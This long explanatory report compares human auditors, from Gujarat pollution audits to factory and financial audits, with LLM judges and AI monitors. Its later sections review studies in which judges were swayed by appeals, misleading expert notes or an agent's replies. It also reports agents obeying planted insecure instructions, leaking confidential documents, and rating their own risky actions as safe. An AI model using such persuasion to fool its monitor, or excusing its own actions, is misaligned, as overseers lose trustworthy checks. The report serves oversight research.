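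The best evidence for rotation comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a study of loan officers who reported on borrowers at a commercial bank. The officers tended to withhold bad news that reflected poorly on themselves, but their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news when they expected to hand a borrower over to a colleague. Officers' careers suffered less when they reported a problem themselves than when a successor exposed it.

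So rotation can work before anyone moves, and can help even if nobody has become too friendly. It depends on the successor examining the earlier work closely and on the employer caring what the successor finds. Bank examiners may respond differently, since they did not make the loans they assess. None of these studies reports whether individual examiners rated a bank more leniently in their fifth year than in their first, which would be a direct test.

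The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar rule for its resident inspectors. At least two work full-time at each nuclear plant site, where they have an office (NRC glossary, *Resident Inspector*). The programme began in 1978. In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) said that its five-year limit on postings appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective. It still planned to try a seven-year limit, saying it aimed to balance objectivity with experience.

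In September 2025 the Commission raised the limit from seven years to ten, so the limit has doubled since 1997. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, attributes the latest increase to continued difficulty in filling the posts. The increase was not based on evidence that inspectors stay objective for a decade.

The agency's manual for inspecting nuclear fuel facilities also includes a remedy that doesn't require relocation. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, "to enhance objectivity" (NRC, 2026). This gives them something to compare their own site with, as Segarra's earlier jobs gave her. When a resident leaves, the manual typically allows about three months of overlap with the successor. The overlap preserves knowledge of the site, but it also gives the departing inspector time to pass on a favourable opinion of the people who run it.

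## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

Bank managers can befriend their examiners, but they can't choose, pay or dismiss them. Many private auditors work for the firms they check, which gives them a reason to be lenient even with managers they have just met. Studies of these auditors help separate the effect of money from the effect of familiarity.

### Environmental audits in Gujarat

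In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced the country's first third-party environmental audit system because inspections by the state regulator had not controlled industrial pollution. Each year, many of the plants most likely to pollute had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

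The court required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

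### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

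Near the end of the second year, the same colleges re-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

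The auditors had also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant. That makes sense if they were writing down a safe number to avoid the cost of measuring, but favouritism would not explain it.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of these plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

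Auditors arranged their visits in advance, whereas the re-checks came as a surprise, so a plant could have run its filters only on audit days and honestly been reported as compliant. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap between audits and re-checks, because plants under the new rules had the same warning and most of the gap disappeared there. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the rates were similar in both groups. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the missing plants, the estimated improvement fell only from 23 points to 19.

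More accurate audits also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old rules and less than three percentage points higher under the new ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

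The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of the cases it acted on where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where it was less than 50% over.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately and because they expected the changes to depend on one another. A plant could bribe an auditor even if the central fund paid well, unless someone re-checked the audits. Auditors would also still win business by being known for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

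They could rule out some explanations, because several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the new system. (An audit firm may employ several teams, so this does not show that the same individuals changed their behaviour.)

There is also some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. But the researchers had assigned auditors again at the start of that year, so some plants probably got a new auditor at the same time. Within each year, reported pollution at these plants had fallen from visit to visit. Duflo and colleagues attribute the decline to plants cleaning up, but auditors could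 also have become more lenient at plants they had already visited.

Even so, the experiment mainly tests incentives rather than exposure to the plant's point of view. Under either set of rules, auditors were due to spend about three days a year at a plant, with much the same access to its managers. Those managers also don't seem to have persuaded the auditors who filed false reports. A particle reading leaves little room for interpretation, so auditors who reported one without taking it must have known they were making it up, and they could do that without adopting the plant's outlook.

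Random assignment replaced auditors whom the plants had picked, so it may have ended some comfortable relationships. The three-year limit had already kept those relationships fairly short.

### From the experiment to national rules

3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator acted on two of its recommendations, random assignment and a predetermined fee. According to J-PAL, software has matched auditors with plants since 2015, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

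India's national rules are less clear. The Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, require auditors to be assigned at random and bar those with family or financial ties to a project (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). But the duties they list for auditors include audits assigned by the company itself, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. By June 2026 the government had made third-party environmental audits mandatory for industry, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

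### Auditors who return to the same factory

Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from overseas factories often require those factories to follow a code of conduct covering issues such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and have auditors check that they comply. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009. In 15% of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the factory before.

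Teams with a returning auditor reported 4% fewer violations, which would reduce the average from 6.5 per audit to 6.2. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer, teams reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9.

Returning auditors might report fewer violations simply because factories improve between visits. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit in the data to 4.4 at its sixth or later. Since no first audit could have a returning auditor, a simple comparison of returning and new auditors would make even perfectly strict auditors look lenient when they returned.

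Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. They also adjusted for the year, the team's size and training, whether the factory knew the auditors were coming, and whether the visit was a narrower follow-up. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned auditors based on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. If so, they were not sending returning auditors to factories they expected to be better.

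These adjustments remove the average improvement, but a particular factory may improve faster than average. Leaving out first audits is a useful check. The table shows the main result, this check and three others that also left out some audits. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Audits included | Number | Returning auditor | Factory or agent paid |
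|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,795 | −4%* | −8%* |
| Without buyers whose audit teams were always all-female | 16,585 | −4% | −8%* |
| Only teams of two or more | 10,648 | −3% | −7%* |
| Without audits under outside standards | 16,044 | −4%* | −6%* |
| Without first audits | 9,266 | −3% | −9%* |

Short and colleagues call their results robust because the estimates barely change, and smaller samples are bound to be less precise. But the effect of a returning auditor passes the test in only two of the five rows, and fails when first audits are left out. It passes in several other checks, such as leaving out factories whose audit teams had unusually high or low levels of training. But those checks keep first audits in, so they do less to rule out faster improvement at some factories. The evidence that familiarity matters here is therefore mixed, while the effect of payment holds up throughout.

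Even if the 4% is real, it may have causes other than sympathy. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they found last time and overlook new ones. A factory could also learn what a particular auditor looks for and fix only that. And because nobody re-checked these audits, some of the additional violations reported by new auditors may have been false alarms.

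General experience had the opposite effect from familiarity with a particular factory. The predicted number of violations rose from 6.1 when a team's longest-serving member had two years at the company to 6.7 when that person had six. A buyer could therefore try sending experienced auditors to factories they have not seen before, to benefit from their experience while avoiding the possible drawbacks of familiarity.

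The study does not show how payment affects what auditors write. Human Rights Watch interviewed auditors who described requests to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or by email instead of in the report. An auditor who complies may have judged the factory correctly but left those findings out of the report.

### Why new financial auditors can do worse

A financial auditor has to learn how a company's accounts work and assess estimates that depend on judgement, such as how many customers will fail to pay, so a new auditor may miss things that one who knows the company would notice. Among American companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998, auditors were more likely to have given no warning in the early years of an engagement than in later ones.

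Bell, Causholli and Knechel's *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* distinguishes two worries regulators have about auditors. Long relationships may make them complacent, and fees for other services may make them give way to management. The study used internal ratings of audit quality. The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* summarises the results on tenure. First-year audits were more likely to get a low rating. Quality then improved quickly at privately held companies, but declined again when tenure was very long. At publicly held companies it rose slowly throughout, and was not significantly better than in the first year until an auditor had served for more than 13 years.

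Quality did not fall from the second year onwards, as it should have if familiarity mainly made auditors lenient. What auditors learned seems to have outweighed any loss of independence for years, and at public companies indefinitely. Public companies face more outside scrutiny, which may help keep their auditors careful. But reviewers inside an accounting firm may share their colleagues' blind spots, so their ratings could miss some leniency.

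Lack of time may explain part of the first-year problem. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* found no drop in quality at companies that hired a new auditor before the end of the third quarter of the financial year. Companies that changed auditors in the fourth quarter or later were more likely to publish misstated accounts. Some of those companies may already have been in trouble, since a late change can follow a dispute over the accounts.

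Losing experienced people can also harm an audit even when the client keeps the same firm. The University at Buffalo (2025) describes a study of 20 large American accounting firms from 2010 to 2017, in which staff departures led to worse audits. This fits the idea that knowledge of clients is valuable, although understaffing could also explain it.

Companies usually choose when to change auditors, which makes it hard to compare new auditors with old ones. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find replacements. Misstatements in these clients' accounts were discovered sooner than those at comparable companies that had kept their auditors. So a new auditor may know less about a company but still be more willing to question what the previous auditor accepted. But the new auditors may also have been unusually suspicious because Andersen had collapsed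 amid the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron.

### What mandatory rotation has achieved

Governments have tried to get a fresh look at companies' accounts by making companies change auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of America's financial markets regulator supported mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress reformed auditing in 2002. Congress did not adopt it, and the United States instead requires the partners in charge of an audit, but not the firm, to rotate after five or seven years. In 2014 the European Union required listed companies and banks to change audit firms, normally after ten years.

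The evidence from that period gave Congress little reason to go further. Computerwoche's *Will Mandatory Auditor Rotation Help?* cites a 2003 study of 562 American companies that had corrected their published accounts, which found no link between how long an auditor had served and how severe the errors were. The article also reports GAO's conclusion that rotating firms might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, partly because of the cost. Later research on partner rotation is mixed. Long relationships with the same audit firm are still associated with slower discovery of misstatements, even where partners rotate.

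Before the experiment began, Gujarat already required plants to change audit firms after three years, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. The reports might have been worse without rotation, but a new auditor whom the plant selects has much the same reason to please it as the old one. Rotation worked better for the loan officers who expected a colleague to take over their borrowers, because their employer cared what the successor found.

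### Pay, choice and familiarity as separate causes

None of these studies randomly assigned familiarity, so its effect is much less certain than the effect of Gujarat's whole package of incentives. Short and colleagues estimated a larger effect for payment than for a returning auditor, but the margins of error overlap.

It also matters whether the firm that pays can choose its auditor. In the labour audits, the buyer usually decided who paid and which company did the audit, so a factory that paid often had little say over who audited it. The effect of factory payment was only 8%. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their auditors and could bargain over the price, and false reporting was widespread. This suggests that the power to pick a lenient auditor does more harm than payment alone, although the two studies measured such different things that they can be compared only loosely. Under Gujarat's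 current system, plants still bear the cost but cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

That system could also test the effect of familiarity more cleanly. If the software really assigns auditors at random, some plants will get an auditor who has been there before. The regulator could re-check samples of audits by returning auditors and by newcomers, with the same fee and assignment method for both. If the returning auditors reported false compliance more often, familiarity would be the likely cause. The result might not apply to financial audits, where a returning auditor can learn much more from earlier visits and management has more room to persuade.

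## AI judges exposed to persuasive content

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, an AI judge has no paying client to lose, so money can't explain any leniency it shows. But it usually has to read text from the party it judges, and that text may include a plea for a good verdict as well as the work itself.

### Why the text under review can sway the verdict

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or approves the output of another model or a person. In the simplest set-up, a developer gives it instructions, a question and one answer, and asks for a score. In a pairwise set-up, it gets two answers and picks the better one. In both set-ups, its verdict depends on everything in its context.

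An AI judge reads the whole answer, including any remark that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. A human examiner could remove a covering note and mark only the work. A language model receives the note, the work and the marking instructions as one sequence of text, and only its training determines how much weight it gives each part. Work that came with an expert's praise was probably better on average in the text the model learned from, so giving weight to such remarks is not absurd. It becomes a fault when anyone can easily add them.

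The effect seems to vary with the subject. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Claims about what most people think moved its scores most on reasoning questions, while claims of expert backing moved them most on factual questions.

An AI judge's explanation may not reveal what influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), hints about an answer's age shifted about 30% of GPT-4o's verdicts on one set of questions, but its written reasons almost never mentioned the hints.

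### Wrong solutions with and without appeals

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Can You Trick the Grader?*, 2025) tested 14 judges on mathematics, where a plea should make no difference. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems, and had GPT-4o write a solution to each with deliberate mistakes. The judges scored every solution from 0 to 5, both unaltered and with an added sentence that appealed to the judge but left the mathematics unchanged. Testing seven kinds of appeal on each benchmark gave 42 comparisons per judge.

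The table shows how much the appeals changed each judge's scores. The first column of figures gives the average change across all 42 published comparisons, and the other two give the extremes.

| Judge | Average change | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +5.2% | +52.9% | −6.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.1% | +10.0% | −1.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | +2.9% | +6.7% | −1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1B | +2.6% | +11.2% | −4.7% |
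| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.4% | +8.0% | −3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +1.5% | +3.4% | −0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +1.3% | +11.9% | −16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +1.1% | +5.4% | −3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.3% | +3.0% | −4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.3% | +4.1% | −3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.3% | +3.7% | −5.9% |
| GPT-4o | −0.7% | +4.2% | −6.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.0% | +3.8% | −5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.2% | +8.4% | −13.0% |

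Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges were vulnerable, and every judge raised its scores in some comparisons. But their measure of the effect's size includes only the comparisons in which the score rose. Across all 42 comparisons, four judges, including GPT-4o, gave slightly lower scores on average to solutions that came with an appeal. GPT-4o raised its scores in only 14 comparisons. Two comparisons on the smallest benchmark, which had 40 questions, contributed a lot to the high average for Llama 3.2 1B.

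Most of the changes were also small in absolute terms. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest rise, the average score it gave on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. It's arguably more worrying that the model gave wrong solutions 3.88 without any persuasive appeal, although the marking scheme also rewarded clarity and completeness. Hwang and colleagues set no pass mark, so the results don't show how many false approvals the appeals would have caused.

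Every solution was wrong, so the results can't show whether the judges that raised their scores had become more lenient in general or worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers also didn't compare the appeals with a neutral sentence, so adding any sentence may have caused some of the change.

Several remedies tested on one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, had little success. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some kinds of appeal but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the appeals more effective, because the judge's reasoning included their language. Having it compare two solutions didn't solve the problem either. In 100 pairs, one set of solutions won 36% of the time without appeals and up to 42% when only that set had them. Combining two kinds of appeal raised this judge's scores by as much as 10.6%, compared with 3.4% for any single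 kind.

### What newer judges show

Those models are old by current standards. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same bias tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Most of the tests altered something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers or their emotional tone. The researchers subtracted the changes that occur when a judge gets the same prompt twice. The 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and they were less biased than the typed decision models. But the same prompts misled both kinds of judge. Emotional tone affected the decision models most. A typical one picked the better answer 99% of the time, but only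 42% of the time after that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone.

AI judges can be misled even when they can check facts for themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, to decide whether an agent had completed its task. The judges had tools to run code, query databases and inspect the files the agent had worked on. They assessed each run three times without any comment and three times with a note stating that an expert had already reached the opposite of the judge's majority verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the type of task.

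In 67–75% of the cases in which the note led the two Claude judges to a wrong verdict, they investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, so lack of evidence was not the main cause of their errors. They were also somewhat more likely to change a correct verdict after a longer investigation, though that may be because harder cases take longer and leave more room for doubt. A real expert's opinion would deserve some weight, so deferring to one is not always a mistake. But in one example, the judge failed the agent because of the note even though it had just confirmed that all 200 rows of a database were in place.

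On four of the five datasets, the notes made judges fail good work more easily than pass bad work. The notes had about half as much effect in the middle of the agent's record as in the judge's instructions. A monitored agent normally controls only its own record, so Brown and colleagues' largest figures probably overstate how far an agent could sway its monitor with such notes.

An emotional plea can also make AI judges harsher. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. About 70–80% of verdicts stayed the same. With the statement, the average verdict became harsher for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and more lenient for five. No model's average moved by more than 0.6 points on a severity scale from 0 to 15. For several models, shifts toward harsher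 and milder verdicts were almost equally common, which random variation would also produce.

### Measuring persuadability without a right answer

Wu's cases were deliberately controversial, so the jurors' verdicts could not be checked against a correct one. Many oversight decisions also lack a correct answer, because they depend on whether a risk was acceptable or an exception reasonable. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) presents a way to study such decisions. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge must be open to persuasion, or a hearing would be pointless, but should not simply side with the better advocate.

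The researchers took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. They then tested 20 set-ups as judges, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner.

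Suttle and Lillis couldn't count mistakes, so they counted wins. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so if arguments made no difference, each advocate in a pair should win about half the time. Suppose that one wins m₁ times and the other m₂ times in n trials. The judge's persuadability with that pair is then

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

This is 0 if the two win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the time, and 0.5 if one always wins.

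Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro with a large reasoning budget was near the bottom of that range at about 67%, and DeepSeek's chat model was at the top.

A low score can also mean that a judge can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest average scores, but it reversed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with 11–18% for the large closed models. In another test, each judge first decided a case without any arguments, then saw the facts again with only an argument for the other side. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 82% of trials,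 and GPT-5.1 in 17–19%. The small model was very easy to persuade, but its average score didn't show this because that score came from trials with two opposing arguments.

To find out whether the persuasive arguments were also good ones, Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the models did. But the models consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro lowest and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5.

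The models may therefore be responding to features that lawyers don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance, so it's hard to say that the models departed from a human standard.

The substance of the arguments did seem to matter somewhat. The researchers had two of the advocates each argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Each advocate did this before four judges. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, though usually by a small margin.

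### When the audited agent can reply

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a May 2026 blog post by Rohit Krishnan on Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment closer to everyday oversight. Krishnan created 150 cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and disclosure in model cards, which describe an AI model and its weaknesses. In each case, an AI agent made a decision supported by some evidence, but not enough to meet a condition in the policy. An AI auditor gave a private verdict. In most cases, the agent then replied to the auditor, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

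In one example, the agent wanted to certify a model that met its overall target but performed poorly for one group of small-business users. Under the policy, such a weakness mattered unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved remedy. The auditor objected that the evidence did not settle whether either exception applied. The agent partly conceded the point, but said that certification with explicit disclosure would be reasonable and that later testing could deal with the weakness.

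Krishnan counted a case as false compliance caused by persuasion if the auditor had first objected, the reply contained no new admissible evidence, and the auditor then found the decision compliant, with or without caveats. This happened in 12% of cases. When he reminded the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence, the figure fell to 4%. In the 25 cases without a reply, there was no false compliance.

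Finding no false compliance in 25 cases without a reply is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁵. This drops to 5% only when p reaches about 11%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to roughly that. It is still some evidence of a difference, because if the true rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 clean cases would occur only about 4% of the time.

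The effect of the reminder is harder to assess, because Krishnan gives the two percentages without the number of cases behind each. If each came from 125 cases, false compliance fell from 15 cases to five, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. If each came from 25 cases, it fell from three to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Krishnan made the cases borderline on purpose, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for ordinary audits. None of the decisions deserved approval, so the experiment could not show how often a reply rightly corrects an auditor, or whether the reminder led auditors to dismiss good replies. A scorer decided whether each reply contained new evidence and whether the final verdict had enough support. Krishnan does not say whether the scorer was a person or a model, and a model might have had the same weaknesses as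 the auditor.

Some of the approvals may have been defensible. If a policy accepts disclosure, a promise to disclose comes close to meeting it, so a verdict of "compliant with caveats" is not absurd. With the reminder, all the remaining failures were in the model-card cases, where this ambiguity is most likely.

Krishnan's experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the reply's argument from the effect of being challenged at all. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose between pairs of answers and then asked them to reconsider. None of 200 verdicts changed after a neutral request, but 49% changed after a challenge that favoured the other answer. In a second test, the researchers picked the favoured answer without regard to the judge's first choice, so about half of the challenges supported that choice. About 19% of verdicts changed,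 and judges moved away from the favoured answer about as often as towards it. In that test, being challenged seems to have mattered more than which answer the challenge favoured. Krishnan's auditors might also have changed some verdicts after a reply that contained no argument, so testing such a reply would be a useful extra comparison.

The form of the exchange also affects how often models change their answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then consider a different answer with full reasoning. On average, the models adopted the other answer 56% of the time when it was presented as a user's reply, and 44% of the time when they saw both answers side by side in a single prompt. GPT-4o mini was the only model that adopted the other answer less often when it came as a reply.

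Replies corrected mistakes as well as causing them. On average, the models gave up 66% of their wrong answers and 45% of their right ones after a reply with full reasoning. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the first answer is right. Suppose a monitor's first verdict is right with probability a, and it always gets a reply in favour of the opposite verdict. At these rates, the reply changes its accuracy by

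0.66(1 − a) − 0.45a

which is positive only if a is below about 59%. A monitor that starts at 80% would fall to about 57%. If it saw both positions side by side instead, it would fall to about 66%. The exact figures won't carry over from exam questions to monitoring, but they show why an accurate monitor has more to lose from a reply than a poor one.

Models differ greatly in how they respond to an opposing argument after giving a verdict. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11–18% of its verdicts when the argument appeared in a fresh prompt, but 55–66% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 changed fewer verdicts when the argument came as a reply (6–11%) than when it appeared in a fresh prompt (17–19%).

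*Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, likewise suggests that monitors approve more rule-breaking actions when agents have more opportunity to argue for those actions.

### Dropping an objection only on new evidence

Krishnan concludes that an auditor's independence depends on the system around the model, including what the auditor sees and when it may change its verdict. He suggests a rule for when an auditor first objects that a condition lacks support. The auditor could change its verdict to compliant only if the agent supplied admissible evidence that met the condition, or if the auditor explicitly withdrew the condition and explained why.

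He also gives the main objection to his own rule, which is that a better argument from old facts can be legitimate. For example, an auditor might object to a purchase because the buyer obtained only one quote, and the agent might correctly reply that a contract already in the file names a sole supplier and that the policy exempts such purchases. The reply contains no new evidence, so the rule would make the auditor maintain its objection and raise a false alarm. It can also be unclear what counts as new evidence, since a fresh analysis of the same data may reveal something nobody had noticed. And a strict rule requires someone to foresee which evidence should count, which removes much of the benefit of using a language model as an auditor.

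Under the second part of the rule, the auditor could cite the contract and withdraw its demand for more quotes. This may not solve the problem of the single quote, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change of verdict. When the judges in Dutta and Moharir's study changed their minds, their new explanations had little in common with the original ones, which suggests they were justifying the change after the fact. A stated reason is still useful because it gives someone else a specific claim to check. For example, a second model could decide whether the reason holds by reading it with the original file but without the agent's reply.

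Dutta and Moharir mention a looser requirement, that a judge identify a substantive error in its first evaluation before changing the verdict. This would let a good argument from old facts change the verdict. It may also let through more bad arguments, since a model inclined to agree with a reply could easily describe its earlier caution as an error.

Krishnan's rule should work best when the condition can be checked against records, such as whether a manager signed a form or a test took place. Whether a weakness is important is a judgement, and both sides can argue about it from the same facts. Krishnan thinks most of the failures that remained after his reminder were of this kind, so the rule may be least helpful for the decisions auditors most need help with.

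His measure can't test the rule, because it counts every approval without new evidence as a failure. Banning such approvals would bring the count to zero by definition, even if auditors then had to maintain mistaken objections. A fair test would also count false alarms, so it would need some cases in which the first objection was wrong and the file already contained the answer. The rule might well do badly on those cases. When Brown and colleagues tried simple safeguards against misleading notes, the judges made fewer harmful changes to their verdicts but also ignored some notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

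## AI monitors judging actions from their own conversation

An agent can get a lenient verdict without arguing with its monitor. Developers often ask an agent to check its own work in the same conversation, so one model is both the monitor and the agent being monitored. For example, a coding agent may change a program and then answer a follow-up question about whether the change is safe.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges an action more leniently when the action comes from its own conversation than when it sees the action in a fresh context. This is the most direct test of shared context so far, because the model and the action stay the same and only the surrounding conversation changes.

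### The same action in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns. User turns contain what a person or program sends to the model, and assistant turns contain the model's replies. A developer can insert text into an assistant turn, which the model then processes as its own earlier output.

Khullar and colleagues compared three formats. In the baseline, the model rates an action that appears in a user turn as an unlabelled proposal. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an assistant turn, and the model rates it in response to a request in the next user turn. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within a single answer.

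The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on three kinds of task. For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software problems and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers checked these ratings against the results of the software's own tests. For code risk, they planted comments in the code with fake maintainer instructions asking for something insecure, and kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. The computer-use tasks included phishing emails, malware pop-ups and a simulated company in which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

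The researchers measured the accuracy of the correctness ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item is rated higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, it would therefore rank about 1 pair wrongly in a fresh context and 8 to 11 in its own conversation.

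A stricter threshold could not fully repair this, because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

In one code-risk setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it judged the patch from its own conversation. Every patch in that setting was insecure, so the result does not show whether false alarms also changed.

Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 rated certain leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and 0 after apparently leaking them itself. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. Random variation alone would have produced a more even split.

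Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested this on only one model and one kind of task, and all the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Position matters more than a statement of authorship

A model's bias towards its own actions depends more on where the action appears in the conversation than on being told who wrote it. When the researchers kept the action in a user turn and told the model that it was the author, the ratings typically stayed within half a point of those for the same action with another model or no author named. Moving the action into an assistant turn had a much larger effect. A developer therefore can't remove the bias by deleting the author's name.

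The bias also shrank, and often disappeared, when another model had written the patch in the assistant turn. The follow-up question therefore can't just be a gentler way of asking, since a gentler question would have raised ratings no matter which model wrote the patch. Models seem to respond to some feature of text that they were likely to write.

In one set of computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though none of the actions came from the model that rated them. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it.

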